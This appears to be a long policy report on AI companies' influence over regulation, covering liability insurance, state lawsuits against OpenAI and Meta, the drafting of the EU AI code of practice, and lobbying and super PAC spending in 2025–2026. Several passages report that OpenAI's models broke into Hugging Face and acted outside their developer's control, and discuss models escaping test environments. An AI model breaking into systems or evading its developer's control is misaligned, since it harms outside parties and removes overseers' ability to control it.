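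Insurers have responded by limiting their cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for harm from generative AI to general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Exclusions are bad for victims when the company can't pay damages. But Shavell's analysis implies that they may improve safety at large labs, because a lab without cover has to pay damages out of its own funds.

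Companies have also tried to shape child-safety laws. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed the companion-chatbot law in the table, which requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured people sue. The same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that trade associations had campaigned against. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. That campaign fits the prediction that companies leave lobbying for broad relief to their trade associations. OpenAI's endorsement of another California bill on children and companion chatbots, in September 2026, does not fit it. But OpenAI already had age prediction and parental controls by then, so a rule requiring such protections would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor without them.

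### The social-media verdicts

Similar lawsuits against social media companies, over addictive design and harm to children, are further along, and several have reached juries. TikTok and Snap settled just before a trial in Los Angeles began in early 2026, as Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) reports, while Meta and YouTube went to trial and lost. In March, a jury also awarded New Mexico $375 million in its case against Meta.

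The campaign group Issue One reports in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying from January to March 2026. It describes this spending as part of a damage-control campaign after the verdicts.

The dates don't support the claim that the companies spent this money in response to the verdicts. The Los Angeles verdict came on March 25, with seven days of the quarter left. At the average rate Issue One gives, about $226,000 a day, the companies would have spent only $1.6 million of the $20 million after it. A total for a single quarter also can't show an increase, and Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had already spent record sums in 2025. The companies might have lobbied more because they expected to lose, but testing that would require earlier figures. Testing for a response to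 the verdicts would require figures from April onwards.

Meta's response to the next trial is better documented. Meta settled with most of the country's attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion in August 2026, less than ten days into the trial of a lawsuit brought by four states. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes a two-hour daily limit for teenagers across Facebook and Instagram and a block on access between midnight and 6 a.m. A court can enforce both, unlike the changes that OpenAI and Character.AI announced on their own.

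The settlement may still have been a good deal for Meta. The payments run over ten years, and Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, argues that the settlement is also a way to constrain TikTok and YouTube. New Mexico's attorney general said it doesn't go as far as what his state won on its own.

The states receive about $5 billion of the total only if Meta's rivals TikTok, YouTube and Snap become subject to equivalent limits and comparable payments, whether through settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta would then also have to tighten its own limits. Meta's offer gives the states a financial incentive to regulate its competitors.

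Meta has a commercial reason to make that offer, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can otherwise move to TikTok. The public may also gain if the limits help. Meta's situation resembles the commitment problem that Laufer and colleagues describe, in which companies would rather have a strict rule for everyone than be careful alone. A chatbot company that settled with the states could ask for similar terms, and its rivals would then face rules they had no part in negotiating.

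The settlement also provides for a better auditor than the one in Illinois. Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on the auditor, who can see raw data and take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. But the public will probably not see the auditor's reports, so parents won't be able to use them to judge whether the limits work.

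### When safety claims become the offence

The eight state suits of October 14, 2026, mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety for harmful products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' examples include OpenAI's age rating for its app and an allegedly unfulfilled pledge to put a larger share of its computing power into safety research. Florida had made a similar case in June, in a complaint that opens by denying a statement from OpenAI's page on parental controls (Florida Attorney General, 2026).

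These suits could cost OpenAI far more than any penalty under California's SB 53. If nine states each won as much as New Mexico won from Meta, OpenAI would owe about $3.4 billion. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The $3.4 billion figure is only an illustration, since the states have proved nothing yet and their laws differ.

As with SB 53, companies can avoid liability for broken promises by keeping their promises or by making fewer of them. These lawsuits would therefore do more for safety if the law also set a minimum for what companies have to promise.

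The FTC is using similar powers at the national level. On the same day as the state suits, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and plans to make senior executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". According to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026), the agency began the investigation in the summer and has not accused either company of breaking the law.

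Both the states and the FTC are looking at incidents that earlier rules missed. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but the state complaints cite the break-in, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The FTC can demand documents before anyone has been hurt, but its powers cover unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and a dangerous experiment inside a lab may not involve any consumers.

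### Harm that nobody can sue over in time

Courts can sometimes act before an injury. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her, and a California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing. She could seek the order because she knew who was threatening her and how. If a model might help a stranger make a biological weapon, no particular person can show a court that they are the likely victim. After an attack, the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

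The chatbot suits also reward work that protects individual users, such as age prediction and parental controls, which does nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer's control. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests that the suits could even increase catastrophic risks, because managers with a limited number of safety researchers have reason to move them off those risks if courts punish only harm to individual users. Some work addresses both kinds of harm, such as training a model to recognise that a user is hiding the purpose of a request. What these lawsuits can achieve depends heavily on how much the two kinds of work overlap, which nobody has measured.

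Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois shield, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should add punitive damages when a model causes a harm that could have been much worse. The extra amount would reflect the expected cost of disasters too large for the lab to pay for.

Suppose a lab's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage beyond what the lab could pay. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If smaller accidents of the same kind happen twice a year on average, a court could add $50 million to the damages for each. The lab would then pay for the catastrophic risk in advance. For the lab in the worked model, this would have the same effect as doubling its liability. The lab would do more safety work but also spend more on influence, so labs would fight hard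 to prevent the change.

To make the calculation, a jury would have to choose a probability that experts dispute. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil wants to relax. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If each small accident in the example caused $1 million of harm, the punitive award would be 50 times that amount.

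Weil would increase punitive damages only to the extent that preventing the smaller harm also helps to prevent the larger one. A teenager's suicide would probably justify only a small addition, or none, because much of the work that prevents such deaths is specific to vulnerable users. The Hugging Face break-in is a stronger case for added damages, since the models acted outside their developer's control. But the harm was modest, and the company harmed would have to decide that suing OpenAI was worthwhile. The scheme would not address a catastrophe that came without smaller accidents first.

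Compulsory insurance, which Weil also supports, doesn't depend on an earlier accident, because an insurer has to set a price before anything goes wrong. But an insurer that covers only the first $500 million of damage has no more financial reason than the lab to prevent the next $500 billion. Courts could make the policy cover some of that larger risk by adding punitive damages for it to awards in accidents small enough to pay for. California would first have to let companies insure themselves against punitive damages, which its law doesn't allow.

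## The EU code of practice: rules drafted with the companies they bind

The European Union has relied more on a regulator than on lawsuits. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. The companies the code would bind had a large say in its text, and much of their influence came from what they knew and whom they could meet.

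### Four duties and thirteen experts

Companies that supply the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers specific to their advanced abilities. The companies must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or who should do it.

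The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed thirteen independent experts to answer such questions. They led four working groups, three of which wrote the safety rules. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. The fourth group dealt with transparency and copyright. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code followed on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late.

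Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must prove some other way that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing means less paperwork and more legal certainty.

### Who got to talk to the drafters

Nearly 400 organisations took part in drafting the code. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that companies that develop large models, about half of them American, had their own workshops with the working group chairs. The other 350 or so organisations attended crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could respond to speakers only with emojis. They had no access to the company workshops and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the minutes. Civil society groups got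 their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and many of their sources are anonymous. But the chairs themselves listed a workshop with model providers among the inputs to their first draft. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the meetings, but the developers still had better access to the chairs.

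It made sense to meet the developers separately, because only they knew how they tested their models and what a given rule would cost them, and they were unlikely to discuss trade secrets in front of hundreds of people. But the other participants got no minutes, even though the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees the Act, could have edited them to protect secrets.

The consultants who helped the AI Office run the process also had ties to developers. One of the three firms, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which would have given them some influence over what the drafters noticed. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the two campaign groups had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

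The developers' access seems to have improved towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, write that a few American companies got private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They also write that some officials had come to judge the code's success by whether big companies signed it, so a company could press for changes by threatening not to sign. Lobbyists rarely have this kind of bargaining power. The threat was weaker than it looked, because the Commission could have made the code the official standard without any signatures.

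### What changed between the drafts

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six systemic risks that every signatory would have to address: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft divided risks into a compulsory list and an optional one. Google and Microsoft then asked the drafters, in identical words, to move discrimination to the optional list, and the third draft moved it there.

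The timing and the shared wording suggest that pressure worked. But the companies had a legal argument, since the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced abilities, and even a simple model can discriminate. The Act also has separate rules for risky uses such as hiring. The experts must have known the definition when they wrote the first draft, so the lobbying may have persuaded them to read it more strictly.

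The drafters' handling of manipulation makes capture a less convincing explanation. In April 2025 Microsoft proposed moving that risk to the optional list too, arguing that manipulation depends on how a company deploys a model. Its paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, is unsigned, but an entry in the German lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), shows that Microsoft sent it to the economics ministry. The drafters refused, and manipulation is still one of four compulsory risks in the final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Automated AI research no longer has its own entry.

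Microsoft's paper makes it possible to compare some of its requests with the result:

| Provision | First draft | Microsoft's request, April 2025 | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Required, with few details | Encourage it, don't require it | Required, with two exceptions |
| Outside evaluators' access to the model | Enough to test it properly | Less emphasis on access to the model's inner workings | "Adequate", for example including inner workings |
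| Manipulation | Compulsory risk | Optional risk | Compulsory risk |
| Near-misses | Report them | Make reports voluntary | Include them if connected to a serious incident |

The rule on outside testing matters most for safety work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the signatory can't find any after reasonable efforts. Microsoft wanted the code to encourage outside testing only if a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. The final code doesn't include the second condition, under which a lab with a good safety team would never have needed an outside evaluator.

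The drafters had their own reasons for the two exceptions, although both resemble Microsoft's other conditions. In the first draft, five months before Microsoft's paper, they had already written that a model similar to safely released ones needed less scrutiny, and asked how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, wrote that no standards yet existed for evaluating such models, and that changing the wording of a question could change the result. Even interface, a think tank that wanted outside assessment by default, proposed an exemption for companies that found no qualified assessor within four weeks. Pressure could better explain why the code says "reasonable efforts" instead of setting such a period, since the vaguer phrase lets a company argue about how hard it had to look.

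Microsoft got most of what it wanted on near-misses. It argued that the Act covers only confirmed incidents, which is a fair reading of the text. As a result, regulators may not hear about a model that escapes its test environment without hurting anyone, a gap that SB 53's incident rules share.

The first draft would also have had companies publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. Under the final code, they publish only summaries, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Full reports can help attackers, and the first draft included a question about when transparency might increase risk. But summaries also spare companies embarrassment. The difference is smaller for the largest labs, because California's SB 53 requires them to publish their frameworks anyway.

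The companies fought hardest over copyright. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" the resistance to the copyright rules. By the third draft, developers no longer had to check the copyright status of other people's datasets, only to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about them. Baumol would expect this, since copyright rules threaten the supply of training data and could cost a developer far more than a few weeks of testing.

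### Influence through information

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules, according to the Dutch research group SOMO (*Innovation or irrelevance*). The total covers many laws, so it can't show how much they spent on the code. It also can't show why the drafters found an argument convincing.

Wei and colleagues tried to find out how such influence works by interviewing experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. They conducted 17 interviews, mostly with Americans from government, universities and advocacy groups, and none with anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked which channels of influence mattered most in American AI policy:

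| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

Donations ranked far below channels that involve ideas and information. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where they have more facts and can produce new ones. Most of the experts feared that influence would lead to weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using rules against competitors.

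Capture is hard to establish because people disagree about what serves the public. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most of them did not think companies had already captured American policy. The counts are also based on opinions rather than observed influence, and the experts gave those opinions before there was much AI regulation to capture.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied what companies write to regulators. They collected public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI, removed very short comments and mass mailings, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

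Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than other groups did, which would be surprising if companies won arguments by overwhelming officials with evidence. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. They were not unusual in citing their own work; universities and advocacy groups, as well as companies, were among the 38 organisations that made 55 percent of all such citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control over what regulators know.

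Tran and colleagues go further and call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the options open to officials, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. The data support this less well, since a group can cite fifty studies in favour of a single policy. They acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment endorsed or whether it changed a regulator's mind.

Counting citations can also miss the most important information. Microsoft's paper on the third draft cites no research, but it refers to articles of the Act, says that there are few expert outside assessors, and proposes specific amendments. It would look poor in evidence by Tran and colleagues' measure, yet an official with a deadline could use it immediately. An official would also struggle to check a company's statement about its own testing, with or without a citation.

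The November study therefore suggests that overloading officials, a channel only one interview had mentioned, is unimportant. It leaves open whether private meetings and withheld facts, which worried the experts more, have an effect, because neither appears in a public file. In Brussels, too, the developers' advantage lay in workshops that other participants couldn't attend.

Developers may have influenced the code most before drafting began. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of a company setting the agenda with a voluntary standard. A year later, the code's first draft required every signatory to have a broadly similar safety framework, with danger thresholds and matching precautions. This could be capture, or regulators adopting a good idea from the people who had thought about it longest. Wei and colleagues note that such self-regulation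 is often beneficial.

### Signatures, paperwork and fines

About 26 companies had signed by August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, five months before the text was final, so its refusal can't have been a response to the finished code.

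Signatories with the most capable models must write a safety framework, follow it, and send the AI Office a report on each model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, includes sections on monitoring models after release, outside assessors, updates to model reports, who is responsible for each risk, and promoting a healthy risk culture. The template also draws on California's SB 53, so a lab can prepare much of the paperwork for the code and the California law at once.

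The Act allows fines on these companies of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, 600 times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. If the lab put the chance of such a fine at 10 percent a year, the expected annual cost would be $60 million. In the worked model, a lab facing a liability of that size spends $4.7 million on safety work and $12.2 million on influence. But the Commission fines companies for breaking rules, not for causing harm, so good paperwork might protect a lab from a fine when it wouldn't protect the lab from a lawsuit.

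The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission gained the power to demand information, inspect models or order recalls only a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027 (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before the new powers took effect, so the incident did not test them. It is too soon to judge how the AI Office will use these powers, which have been in force for four months.

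Signatories also have a continuing say in what the code means. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently. The taskforce should help the office learn how the rules work in practice, but it also gives the companies a regular chance to argue for lenient readings.

Meanwhile, the Commission has proposed changing the Act itself. Its November 2025 proposals, known as the Digital Omnibus, would also change Europe's data protection law, according to Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026). The main delay proposed for AI applied to the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, not to the duties of general-purpose models. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compares the proposals with what technology companies had requested. Even where the two match, the Commission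 might have proposed similar changes without those requests, because it had promised to make European firms more competitive.

The Commission had already abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm. As in California, the documentation requirements survived without the proposed liability rules. Nemitz and Oueslati think American courts could partly make up for this by treating a failure to follow the code as a lack of reasonable care. A jury might well consider that argument, though a voluntary foreign code would be only one piece of evidence among many.

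### Where the effort went

The code has clearly produced documentation. It also attracted a great deal of lobbying, much of it about copyright rather than safety. Not all of that lobbying was rent-seeking, since some of the companies' objections were sound and the drafters rejected others.

There is less evidence that the code increased safety work. Leading labs were already using outside evaluators and writing safety frameworks, so the main change for them would be giving evaluators deeper access. The code could change more at a company like xAI, which scored near the bottom of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and has accepted the whole safety chapter.

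Outside evaluators could supply the missing evidence by publishing how long they had with each model, which versions they saw, and how often a company changed a release because of what they found. If those figures improve for models released after August 2026, the threat of fines is probably leading to safety work. If companies often report that they couldn't find a qualified evaluator, the exception has become a way to avoid outside evaluation.

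## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Federal lobbying and election spending in the United States are easier to measure than influence through private workshops in Brussels, because companies must report their lobbying spending every quarter and political committees must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). These records help to test whether labs' spending on influence leaves less money for safety work. The sums look too small to have that effect, but even a cheap campaign could reduce safety work by weakening a rule.

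### Federal lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news arm of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

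Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while OpenAI went from $560,000 to $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the second quarter Anthropic spent $1.97 million, OpenAI $1.2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million. These figures total $4.4 million, but POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for the same quarter. Perhaps POGO counts payments to outside lobbying firms differently, but whatever the reason, the two sources can't safely be combined into one trend.

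The labs are still a small part of AI lobbying. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

Much of the labs' lobbying has little to do with safety rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, defence procurement and cybersecurity. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models in classified settings, which may explain part of the increase in its lobbying spending. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among Anthropic's other lobbying subjects. The disclosure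 forms list subjects and bills but not positions, so a company that reports lobbying on safety standards might want them stricter or weaker.

### Two networks of super PACs

AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. They often work alongside dark money groups, which don't have to name their donors.

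Leading the Future, the largest industry network, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's tracker page *Leading the Future*, which uses FEC records, shows that the network raised $80.8 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly. In April 2026, the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million with its affiliates (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). The higher figure may include money for its nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose donors.

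Public First, the rival network, favours stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and had given a total of $40 million by November (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). Anthropic barred the group from using the first $20 million to influence federal elections (Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*). But a gift that pays for the nonprofit's policy work frees other donors' money for elections, which weakens the restriction. Anthropic's chief executive and staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs (Citation Needed's *Public First*).

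| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Aim | One light national framework in place of state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without them |
| Spent on federal candidates | $37.6 million | About $26 million |
| Largest single target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
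| Competitive races in November 2026 | Lost all three that it entered | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |

Meta put $45 million into a super PAC to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Smaller groups funded by tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors attacked candidates they saw as close to the industry.

In federal elections, Gage counts $44.4 million from super PACs that favour stricter rules and $27.9 million from the industry side. Citation Needed's higher figure for Leading the Future would narrow the gap but not close it. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The industry side may still have spent more overall, since federal totals leave out campaigns for state office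 and issue advertising by nonprofits.

### New York's RAISE Act

Leading the Future spent more to defeat Alex Bores than to defeat any other legislator. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

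Technology companies and their associations lobbied against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul then asked for a version much closer to California's SB 53 and signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
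| Models posing an unreasonable risk | No release | No such ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Removing the release ban was probably the most valuable of these changes to the labs. A fine of $10 million is small for a company with billions in revenue, but a ban could have held back a new model for months. The ban was also the part of the bill most directly tied to safety work, because it would have required a lab to reduce a model's risks before selling it, not just publish a document.

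Most of the election spending came later. In the first half of 2026, Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against him (Transformer, *Think Big*, 2026). One attack ad used the phrase "chaotic patchwork" to criticize the RAISE Act, according to a story carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026). Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million supporting him (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, 2026). The two groups spent $23.2 million in total, while Fortune (2026) puts the AI-linked total at $27 million, which probably includes allied groups.

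Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future therefore defeated its target but did not get a more sympathetic candidate. Public First lost despite spending almost twice as much as Leading the Future.

The $8.16 million makes more sense as deterrence than as an attempt to save money on the RAISE Act. Hochul had already signed the law, and the sum was eight times the maximum fine for a first violation. Nearly all of the network's spending against candidates targeted Bores, and one expensive defeat might discourage legislators elsewhere from sponsoring stronger bills. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces this strategy to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC punished critics and rewarded allies in both parties in 2024.

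There are few signs that the deterrence worked. The Illinois legislature passed its audit law in May, while the campaign against Bores was under way. In Utah, the White House had pressed the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia made an issue of AI companies' political money and won his state Senate race in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). These examples can't rule out an effect, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

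### The campaign for one federal rule

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the industry still needed Congress to pass a law overriding the states.

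Supporters of pre-emption argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Conflicting rules do waste money, and a company that says so isn't necessarily seeking rents. But the argument is weak for catastrophic-risk laws, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a lab can use largely the same safety framework in all three states. It is stronger for the many state bills on other subjects, such as chatbots, hiring and deepfakes.

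How pre-emption affects safety work depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law at least as strict as the Illinois one would extend audits to the whole country. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, labs would keep only the safety work they want to do anyway. Anthropic gave its money to Public First Action partly to oppose pre-emption without a federal replacement.

Limits on liability may be worth more to AI companies than relief from disclosure rules. The chatbot lawsuits rely mostly on state law, including the rules on negligence and defective products. Citation Needed describes Leading the Future as seeking a federal framework that would override stronger state rules on liability and consumer protection. A broad enough version would work like the liability shield that failed in Illinois, and it might not even require developers to publish a safety plan in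 return. Most statements in favour of a national framework leave unclear whether it would displace lawsuits, and a legislator could reasonably ask about this first.

The funding of this campaign only partly fits the worked model's prediction that labs will free-ride on each other's lobbying. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million (93 percent) of the $80.8 million the network reported. A venture capitalist with shares in many AI companies gains from a rule that helps all of them, so has less reason to free-ride than a single company. The model leaves out investors, and this evidence suggests it should include them.

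### The November 2026 results

By late October, the two networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

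The network's largest spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Counts of the spending range from $3.2 million to $5.2 million, partly because they cover different committees and dates. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Candidates backed by the network also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

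Party explains most of the results, so they do not show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The Democrats backed by the pro-safety group Public First won, while the Republicans it backed mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat won with support from Leading the Future against a Republican supported by Public First. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

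Victories in safe seats are weak evidence that the money sways elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, describes a strategy of giving modest sums to near-certain winners, which raises a group's success rate and may earn some loyalty. How those members of Congress vote on pre-emption will show whether the strategy worked.

For now, the election has made a light federal framework harder to pass. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills and was supported by Public First. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

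### Does the money come out of safety budgets?

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. Suppose that it had paid for all $7.5 million of the lobbying that POGO counted for that quarter, including Nvidia's and OpenAI's. This would have taken 0.04 percent of its revenue:

7.5 / 17,000 = 0.00044

Anthropic spent about $3.6 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and has donated $40 million to Public First Action. Lobbying and donations together come to about $43.6 million, or about 0.26 percent of its revenue in a single quarter.

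No lab publishes its safety budget in dollars. The nearest figure is Anthropic's rough estimate that safety work took 6 percent of its research computing in one week of July. If that share held all year, safety computing would cost as little as $43.6 million only if all the company's research computing cost no more than

43.6 / 0.06 = $727 million

a year. The real figure is almost certainly much higher. The $727 million is about 4 percent of one quarter's revenue, and Gan calculated that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing. Safety researchers' pay would come on top. So Anthropic probably spends several times as much on safety as on politics, though nobody outside the company can confirm it.

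The case that political spending crowds out safety work is even weaker for OpenAI. The company spent about $2.2 million on lobbying in the first half of the year. The Brockmans' $25 million was their own money, so OpenAI could not have spent it on safety instead. The same applies to Andreessen and Horowitz.

The growth in lobbying does not show that AI companies have turned from building products to seeking favours. Anthropic's lobbying spending in the second quarter was a little more than double that of a year earlier, while its revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Lobbying therefore took up a smaller share of its revenue, as one might expect of any firm that grows quickly and attracts regulators' attention.

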